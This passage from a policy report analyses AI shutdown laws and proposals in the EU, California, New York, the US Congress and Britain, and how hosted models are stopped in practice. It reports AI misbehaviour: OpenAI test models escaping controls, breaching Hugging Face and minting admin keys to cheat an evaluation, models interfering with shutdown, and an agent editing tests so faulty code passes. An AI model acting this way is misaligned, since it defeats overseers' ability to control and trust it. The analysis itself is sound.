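| What it stops | Individual chips, whatever they are running | Dangerous AI projects, including training and use |
| Who has to act | A regulator and a chip producer | Many governments, including the US and China |
| What it needs | Chips with the feature built in | Agreed rules, inspections and enforcement as well as technology |
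| How long it lasts | Until the regulator renews the licence | Potentially decades |

MIRI's follow-up, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), sets out technical measures governments could use for a coordinated halt. It also says the design should preserve AI's benefits and let governments lift the halt once they are sure AI is safe. The term "off switch" could therefore suggest a broader and more permanent shutdown than MIRI was proposing.

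The institute acknowledged that governments could abuse an off switch "for authoritarian ends", but thought that careful design and shared enforcement by several countries could reduce the risk. It argued that even people who doubt its warnings about extinction should support building an off switch, because it would help with other security threats. But those people have less to gain from an off switch and just as much to fear from its abuse, which weakens the argument.

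The bigger difficulty was getting the United States and China to cooperate. In November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, another MIRI proposal, acknowledged that as of mid-2025 neither country was worried enough to agree to a halt. It also warned that an agreement could be undermined by secret data centres or by new methods that needed much less computing power. Checking for secret data centres would require knowing where the world's AI chips were. Less than four months earlier, China had summoned Nvidia over the suspicion that Americans could locate the company's chips.

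## Which shutdown rules became law, and how were later bills written?

The European Union has enacted a requirement that people be able to stop certain AI systems, but it has not yet taken effect. California and New York passed laws on frontier models in 2025, and neither law includes a shutdown requirement. In 2026, American and British lawmakers tried to go further than SB 1047 by letting a government order a shutdown directly.

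### A stop button in the EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to decide who gets a loan. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

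The stop function in Article 14 is similar to the emergency stop on a factory machine. An employee who notices a screening tool rejecting every applicant over 50 could stop the tool. But the tool may depend on a general-purpose model that another company hosts. That model would keep running for its other users, and Article 14 gives nobody a way to shut down a frontier model.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

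A separate part of the act covers general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is much closer to a shutdown order, but it applies only to the EU market, so a developer could comply by closing its service there while running the same model elsewhere.

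The act also leaves unclear what recalling an open-weight model would mean, because it defines recall for AI systems (getting them returned, taken out of service or disabled) but not for models. EU law still has no clear answer to the question Baroness Stowell asked Meta in 2023.

### California and New York left the clause out

SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

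SB 53 gives some legal force to promises like the ones companies made in Seoul. If a company's framework commits it to stop developing a model under certain conditions and it continues anyway, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the law doesn't require a company to include such a condition, and a company can remove one if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

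New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has no shutdown duty either. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

The two laws' sponsors mainly gave reasons for a lighter approach in general. Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, said he had based it on the work of the expert group that Newsom set up after the veto, whose leaders included Li. The group favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Senate, told TechCrunch in June 2025 that he had designed it not to chill innovation by startups and academic researchers, as critics had often said SB 1047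 would. The shutdown clause had attracted so much criticism that leaving it out was probably an easy choice.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which revived the shutdown duty. Its title uses the phrase "kill switch", which Wiener had called misleading, but its provisions refer only to a "technical capability" to shut technology down.

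In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argued that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as carrying out financial transactions or controlling transport. He said that these systems could go rogue or resist human intervention, and that the government needed clear authority to stop them. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compared the requirement to the brakes on a car. He argued that developers who could stop their AI agents could release them faster and for more important work.

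The bill would cover companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would exempt companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

Because a model released in 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, a literal reading of the revenue test would exempt its developer from the duty for that model until 2028. The developer might well have replaced the model by then. The drafters presumably meant revenue from a company's large models in general. The Secretary of Homeland Security could fix this when updating the definitions, which the bill requires the department to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

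Within the same 90 days, the department would have to issue rules requiring each company to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from running (the bill's term is "inference")
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department considers risky or unlawful
- shut the system down

The bill does not define the last action or explain how it differs from the first. Stopping inference may only require a company to stop producing replies, while a shutdown may also require it to take stored copies offline. The list also omits training runs, the first item in SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown.

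The department must also consider milder measures for a company to use when there is evidence of a credible risk. These include slowing the model down, limiting who can use it, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and suspending it. A company could also move anything that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. This is a useful addition because SB 1047 mentioned the disruption a shutdown might cause but suggested no fallback.

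However, the department only has to *consider* these measures, so it could require only the four basic actions. The department has 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies might have to comply with the rules three months before they see any guidance.

### When Homeland Security could order a shutdown

SB 1047 left the first decision to the developer, with a court as the backstop. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means one of the following:

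- something or someone sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

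People described this trigger in several ways, none quite accurate. Rozen (2026) wrote in the Reuters article *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that officials could shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) referred to models the government considers too dangerous. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, said the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

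Danger alone would not justify an order, because an incident must already have happened. But the incident need not be serious, since only one of the four kinds involves harm. Suppose a coding agent quietly edits a test so that its faulty program passes. The agent is pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and may also be hiding what it did. Read literally, the bill would require the company to report this to the department within 15 days. The department could not reasonably shut down the whole model over it, because the bill requires any order to be "proportionate". But companies might have many such incidents to report.

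A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, notify users where it could, and confirm to the department that it had complied. The department would then check, for instance by inspecting the site. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, so an order would stop the model without destroying it, unlike the deletion orders in early versions of SB 1047.

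The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, which is a serious omission because an order could shut down a company's main product.

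The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, including defying an order. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its model would owe a year's earnings after 25 days. A company that earned $10 billion a year would take in about $27 million a day, so it could in theory defy the order and still earn more than it owed in penalties. But the department could ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court.

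| | SB 1047, final text | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a shutdown | The developer, or possibly a court after a lawsuit | The developer, or the Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What triggers it | Conditions the developer wrote down in advance; for a court, a breach of the law | For an order, an incident that has already occurred |
| Stopping training | Required | Not mentioned |
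| Copies of open-weight models | Excluded unless the developer controls them | No express exclusion |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent, and only after harm or an imminent threat | $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating the emergency provisions |

A company that only publishes a model's weights would probably fall outside the federal bill, because it does not offer a hosted service and earns little or nothing directly from the downloads. If the company also sold access to a hosted version and earned enough from the model, it would have to be able to "shut down such technology", and the bill does not limit this requirement to copies the company controls. SB 1047's opponents had found much the same gap in its early drafts.

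The department could close the gap by rule, because it must consider how companies make their weights available when it updates the definitions. Lieu seemed to have hosted models in mind. He told CNBC on 6 August that the bill had to pass that year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI Kill Switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

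### Would the bill have applied to the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu was referring partly to the incident that he and Moran had cited when they introduced the bill. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards and put controls in place to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

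Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) reported that the models did this to cheat on the test. OpenAI later found that the models had affected more outside organisations than it first thought. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) mentions customer environments on other AI infrastructure services.

Lieu and Moran's announcement blamed a model called GPT-5.6 Sol and said that their bill "addresses the problems caused by" the incident. The bill's own wording makes that doubtful. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out, a covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this breach began inside a test. (Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system on purpose to find its flaws.)

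Some exclusion for testing makes sense. Researchers deliberately provoke models into lying or resisting shutdown, and if it counted as an incident every time they succeeded, companies would have a reason to test less. But the bill does not specify what happens when a model leaves the test environment.

The exclusion arguably ends at that point, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's controlled environment. Hugging Face also had not agreed to take part in a test.

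The opposite argument relies on the words "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined. Red-teaming is structured testing that must, among other conditions, take place in a controlled environment, so the bill seems to allow for structured testing outside one. OpenAI's evaluation was also still running, and the models were still trying to do well on it. A company that wanted to avoid an order could say the whole episode was a test that went wrong.

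A court would probably prefer the first reading, because the second would exempt an AI system just because of where it started, even if it was attacking other people's computers. But a department facing an emergency would want clearer authority. California's SB 53 has a narrower exclusion in its rule on reporting models that deceive their developers to get around controls, exempting only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to draw out hacking, not an escape, so the California wording would make it harder to treat the escape as part of the test.

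A second problem is that the bill may not cover models that a company uses only internally. In its August account, OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to such a model, which it used for research. Broadband Breakfast read the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, which would leave that model out. The text is less clear, because it applies that condition to the company and defines a covered system only by the cost of the computing power. One could therefore argue that OpenAI, once covered because of its commercial models, would also have to be able to shut down an expensive model it had never released. But the bill refers to offering and earning money from "such technology", which suggests that the drafters were thinking of one commercial system at a time.

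The dates help explain the mismatch. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models' involvement on 21 July. The drafters evidently wrote the exclusion before they could have read about the breach. Lieu and Moran then cited the breach in support of the bill but kept the exclusion.

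The sponsors' other example fits the AI Kill Switch Act no better. They said that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were so good at hacking that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, described the American action more narrowly in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), as withdrawing foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. By the sponsors' account, the concern was what the models could do, not something they had done. The Act would not let the department order a shutdown for that reason alone, so officials would still have needed the export law.

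In late November 2026 the bill was before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before its term ended in January. If Congress does not, he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, however, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and their party will control the House.

### Britain's proposed last-resort power

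In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. Eleven other MPs supported it, including two Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) uses the term "last-resort powers" rather than "kill switch".

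Sobel's clause would have allowed regulations letting a government minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems that a data centre had made available to many people or to essential services. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer systems, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks included large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

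This threshold is much higher than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, under which an AI system that hid one action from its monitors could trigger an order. The minister would also have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. A company could have asked the High Court to cancel certain enforcement measures or award compensation.

The clause set out how a shutdown would work in more practical detail than the American bill. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act requires anyone to practise a shutdown. After a shutdown, data centres would have had to report what went wrong and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting.

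MPs debated the bill on 16 June, and it went to the House of Lords without Sobel's clause. In August, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron tabled a revised version of the clause, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The revised clause placed duties on AI companies as well as data centres, with up to two years in prison for failing to meet them.

The peers also widened the definition of an emergency, which matters for a case like OpenAI's. Sobel's version applied only if the AI system at fault was available to the public or to essential services. The Lords version also covers a system "operating from data centres", and it has no exclusion for testing. If an unreleased model escaped from a test and threatened to cause a catastrophe, the minister could shut down the data centre running it, provided the centre was within Britain's jurisdiction.

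Newspapers and websites called this a "kill switch" too, as in Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). The government rejected the idea in September. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the BBC as saying that the government's opposition made the proposal unlikely to become law.

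Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government also declined to support Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but was considering narrower measures. On 19 October it tabled its own amendment to the cyber security bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

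## What could a shutdown provision actually stop?

A court or a minister can order a shutdown, but the people who carry it out mostly work for the model's developer or the data centres it uses. How much they can stop depends on how much they control. A developer can take a hosted model away from its users in an evening, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it can do very little about weights that other people have copied.

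### How to turn off a hosted model

The developer would usually start by cutting off its users. It can refuse requests that arrive through its website, its apps and the interface that other companies' software connects to. Companies routinely do this on a small scale. *Beyond Training* (2026), a classification of ways to govern models in use, lists slowing down a customer's requests, suspending a customer and retiring an old version of a model. OpenAI gives customers notice by email and on a web page before it retires a model. The last item on the list is closing the whole platform in a catastrophe, which no company does routinely.

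To stop a model completely, the developer has to end the program on every machine in every data centre. Refusing requests leaves copies running, because the company's own staff may be using some and others may be partway through long tasks. The developer already has the commands to stop individual copies, but stopping all of them at once is unusual. It also has to turn off any software that automatically replaces copies that fail. If cloud companies such as Amazon or Google offer the model too, the developer may need their help.

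AI agents act as well as answer, so shutting one down also requires revoking its access to the accounts it uses. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, explains that the model inside an agent only produces a request, such as one to send an email, and an ordinary program carries it out using passwords and digital keys. Revoking those keys stops the agent from using the accounts they open, whatever the model produces. Security teams revoke keys routinely, but the developer may not control all of them. A bank that has given an agent access to its accounts, for example, may have to withdraw that access itself. A payment instruction sent before the shutdown will still go through unless someone cancels it.

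Halting a training run is relatively simple. Developers save the model's weights at intervals in case the hardware fails, so a stopped run loses only the work since the last save, though the idle chips still cost money.

Finally, the developer has to secure the weights so that nobody restarts the model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI (2026) deactivated the internal research model involved, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. A large developer may also have to track down backups, versions saved during training and fine-tuned variants, which could well take longer than the rest of the shutdown.

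The June 2026 case shows how quickly the first steps of a shutdown can happen. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it removed both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had disabled them late the same day. Its other models kept running.

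### Five cases

The table assumes that each measure exists and works as intended. Remote chip disabling is still only a proposal.

| Case | Halting pledge | Shutdown capability | Shutdown order | Remote chip disabling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse through a hosted service | Prevents it only if the company stops before release | Stops it; suspending the account is often enough | Stops it if the developer is within the authority's reach | Stops it eventually, along with everything else on the chips |
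| A model misbehaving on its developer's machines | Prevents it if the company stops development early enough | Stops it if staff notice and still control their own systems | Useful if the developer refuses to act | A slow backstop |
| Stolen weights | Prevents theft only of models the company never builds | Stops the developer's copies, not the thief's | Can stop a copy in a data centre that the authority can find and reach | Can stop copies on chips that have the feature, if the regulator knows which |
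| An open-weight release | Works only before release | Stops the developer's copies, not downloaded ones | Can stop copies in some data centres, but hardly those on personal computers | The same as for stolen weights, but with many lawful users affected |
| Harm done before anyone notices | Prevents it only if tests reveal the danger first | Prevents further harm | Prevents further harm, probably later | Prevents further harm, later still |

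Misuse through a hosted service rarely calls for a full shutdown. In the June case, Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic replied that other publicly available models could find the same software flaws. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used another model. Anthropic eventually dealt with the problem without taking the model away from everyone, by adding a filter that redirects some cybersecurity requests to a less capable model. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June.

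A shutdown capability should work well when a model misbehaves on its developer's machines, because the developer has the weights, the hardware and the keys. It may work less well if the developer has lost control of those keys. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure during the OpenAI incident. It also reports that on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, another model in a separate test used material the agents had left behind to create a new administrator key. Hugging Face had by then stopped the agents on its own servers, but agents were still breaking into systems at OpenAI. A developer in that position has to find and revoke keys it never meant to issue.

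Tests since 2025 have found that some models interfere with attempts to shut them down, and researchers disagree about why. Perez concludes that a shutdown has to rely on controls that an agent cannot change, rather than on instructions to comply.

Copies run from stolen or openly released weights are harder to shut down, and SB 1047's final text covered them only if the developer controlled them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, the MIRI paper, describes shutting down an AI system as fairly straightforward if it runs only in data centres, and much harder once it has spread to personal computers. A thief who wanted to run a frontier model for many users would probably need a data centre, so an authority might find someone to send an order to. An openly released model may be on thousands of machines whose owners have done nothing wrong.

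An authority may not need to find every copy of an AI system that is out of control. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), containing such a system means ending its ability to spread and operate freely, both globally and locally, so an isolated copy can remain. But shutting down the developer's servers falls far short of that standard if a stolen model is running in several countries.

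A pledge to halt development could prevent the theft or release of a dangerous model, because there would be no weights to steal or release. But it depends on the company recognising the danger in time, and it offers little help once the model exists. Perez compared the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (after its 2026 rewrite) and found that none provided for halting a model already running.

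### Noticing in time

A shutdown can prevent only harm that hasn't happened yet. The Decoder reported that the agents in the Hugging Face breach carried out about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, roughly five a minute. OpenAI took ten days from the intrusion to tell Hugging Face that its own models were responsible, according to Tom's Hardware.

OpenAI had earlier chances to act. On 27 June, about two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool alerted its staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network, and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios reported that about a month before that alert, another team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI could presumably have ended the evaluation with ordinary commands. It later acknowledged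 that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by AI agents on its servers before it knew whose agents they were. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government could not have ordered the right company to act until someone had worked that out. A similar problem arose in a 2025 exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that establishing who was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

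Perez also looked at how often people stop harmful AI systems in practice. He had two language models classify about 1,400 reports from the public AI Incident Database and kept 1,213 after screening. In 972 of these, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system before the harm had run its course. A stop had been available in 340 of the 972, but nobody used it. In the other 241 cases, something did stop the system, but only 32 of those stops came from a built-in technical control. In the rest, a company, regulator, court or service provider intervened.

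These figures are a rough guide at best. Harms that someone quietly prevented are less likely to enter the database, and most of the reports concern problems such as deepfakes and misinformation rather than agents. For the more autonomous systems, Perez found that the missing element was usually the technical ability to stop them. But most of those systems were vehicles and robots, so his data provide little evidence about software agents.

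Better monitoring would help trigger a shutdown sooner. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged about 95 percent of an agent's violations, on average almost four steps in advance. An agent may take four steps in only seconds, so the system would probably have to pause automatically and leave a person to decide whether to restart it.

Training people to act would help too. In February 2026, a man's clothing got caught in an escalator near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents don't prove that the campaign worked, but they make the emergency exercises in Britain's proposed clause seem sensible.

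### When hospitals and banks depend on the model

Cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause the leak or explosion that the operators were trying to prevent. Perez uses this example to argue that some systems need an orderly shutdown, with trained people following set steps. Similarly, if a bank relies on a widely used AI model to screen payments for fraud, or a hospital relies on it to flag urgent scans, stopping the model without warning could hurt people who had nothing to do with the original danger.

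Anthropic raised a version of this objection in June, arguing that a narrow way around its safeguards shouldn't be "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's older models were still available, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. The episode is weak evidence of how hospitals would cope if they lost a model they had used for two years.

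One reply is that the authorities should try milder measures first. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a range of corrections, from restricting particular users, features or uses to shutting down the model. Lieu used the June order to argue for the AI Kill Switch Act. He called export controls a "blunt trade instrument" and complained that Washington had no options "between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world".

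Another reply is that hospitals and banks need a fallback anyway, because hosted models also go down by accident. An organisation that can't manage a day without a model is already taking a considerable risk. It could keep a manual procedure or a second supplier ready, although the second supplier's model might behave differently in the same software and would need testing beforehand. These preparations would help less in a long shutdown.

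Lawmakers have also paid little attention to what happens after a shutdown. Perez examined 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found none with a complete account of how to coordinate a shutdown, what to preserve and when to restart. Fable 5 came back after more than two weeks of negotiation, and customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services waited slightly longer than Anthropic's own.

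The disruption from a sudden stop is a good reason not to use a full shutdown for minor problems. But leaving a dangerous model running could do more harm, so the disruption is a weak argument against being able to shut a model down at all.

### Would a company turn off its own product?

A developer that withdraws its main product loses revenue, and its customers may not come back. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for responding to AI incidents, lists potential harm to the company and coordination problems among the obstacles to withdrawal. A company may reasonably fear that if it stops alone, its rivals will take its customers.

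Vague promises make it easier to give in to this pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one company's commitment to pause development "when necessary" and, as a last resort, to remove a model from the market. The reviewers wanted to know exactly what would trigger either step. Without defined triggers, the company can keep deciding that neither step is necessary yet.

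Companies do sometimes stop their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI paused a model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that this incident was separate from the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI also delayed the release of its Astra model and accepted slower research in exchange for tighter controls. But it had not yet released either model, so no paying customers lost access. Anthropic did withdraw Fable 5 from its customers, because the government had ordered it to.

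The best argument for shutdown orders is that an official doesn't lose sales when a model goes offline. But officials can have other motives. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company declined to supply a model without safeguards against its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The government gave a different reason for the June order, but a company in Anthropic's position would want a court to check that reason. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

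### Could the mechanism become a target?

Six days after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the Washington Examiner published *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), which described the bill itself as dangerous. The essay opens with an imaginary rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. The writers, who describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, argue that a kill switch would not fix this and would "invite new risks and dangers" for critical infrastructure. They prefer rigorous testing, secure design and resilience.

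The example shows that a shutdown capability could fail because the developer might lose access to the controls. But contrary to the headline, the switch in the example doesn't cause the disaster. A developer could reduce the risk of being locked out by keeping a separate way to cut the servers' power or network connection.

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, explains more fully how a switch could cause harm. Its writer regards the required controls as a backdoor that attackers would look for. As AI agents become part of banking, power grids and water systems, someone who broke into the controls could take many essential services offline at once. The writer acknowledges that the comparison with the Clipper Chip is imperfect, because that device put the privacy of messages at risk, whereas a shutdown control affects whether a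 service is available. (The article also says the Chip Security Act mandates a kill switch, which its later drafts expressly do not.)

Attackers target safety systems. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. An AI agent can also be too willing to stop. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

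Much of the risk of an attacker misusing a shutdown mechanism exists without a new law, because the developer of a hosted model can already turn it off and anyone who took over the developer's systems could do the same. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the company carry out a shutdown and does not require a switch in a government office. Britain's proposed clause would add a secure channel between data centres and a minister, which would give attackers another target to break into or imitate. The security objection is stronger against switches inside chips or downloaded models, as in the disputes over Nvidia and SB 1047.

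Developers can also protect their shutdown controls by keeping the keys away from the systems that agents use, requiring two people to approve a full shutdown, and checking that an order came from the authority named on it. These checks slow the response, so it makes sense to require fewer of them for suspending one account than for stopping an entire model.

The CyberScoop writer also asks which foreign governments would want to run American agents if Washington can have them turned off. This is a fair worry, but rejecting the bill wouldn't remove it, because the US government cut off foreign users of two American models in June without such a law.

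### RAND's study of last resorts

All of these measures work only if someone can find the machines running the model and reach the people in charge of them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do if that were no longer possible. His scenario was an AI system that has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considered only technical options that might work globally, at short notice and without other countries' help, which excluded local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

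The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimated that covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, the walls of a data centre might protect the computers inside. The pulses could also wreck power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

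Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but no one country controls it. The United States might have some leverage over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based there. If those servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day from stored records, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would mean cutting off more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. Disabling the busiest 10 or 20 exchange points and some key cables could disrupt most traffic, but it wouldn't remove the AI from the computers it had already reached.

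Vermeer's third option is to use other AI programs against the rogue one, either to use up the computing power it needs or to find and delete it. He thought this relatively more likely to work but highly speculative, partly because a program strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself be hard to control. He would ideally include a kill switch in the program that uses up computing power so that people could stop it after the crisis, but he suggested that they might leave the switch out because the rogue AI could find and use it.

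Vermeer concluded that existing tools were unlikely to provide a reliable answer to such a crisis, so preventing one was essential. He recommended that governments and companies plan together so that they could respond quickly with local and national measures instead of relying on one country to act alone. He called his analysis preliminary, and it covers a situation far more extreme than the July 2026 breach, after which OpenAI could still deactivate its model.

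## Did the phrase help or mislead the public?

People could probably tell from the phrase "kill switch" that lawmakers and campaigners wanted a way to stop a dangerous AI system, but the phrase gave them a poor idea of what any particular provision could stop. No experiment appears to have tested the phrase itself, so the evidence comes from polls on related questions and from studies of other words for AI.

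### The case that it helped

The principle behind the phrase is that people should be able to stop a machine that is doing harm. Anyone who has seen the red button on an escalator understands it. Official language is harder to follow. According to the U.S. House of Representatives, the purpose of the AI Kill Switch Act is to make certain entities "maintain a technical capability with respect to shutting down certain technology", a description that doesn't mention AI.

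A concrete proposal may also appeal to people who distrust regulation in general. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI as they heard them. The conservatives were warier of "more regulation" than of specific measures, such as requiring companies to have a "kill switch" for a crisis. But participants supported all six proposals in the script, and the other five were specific too, so the phrase "kill switch" may have added little to the support.

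The argument that the phrase drew attention to dry documents is strongest for Seoul, where "kill switch" helped put a single sentence of a voluntary agreement in headlines around the world. SB 1047 didn't need the phrase to get attention. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, a long explainer from August 2024, covered the bill's safety tests, public computing service and whistleblower protections without mentioning the shutdown clause.

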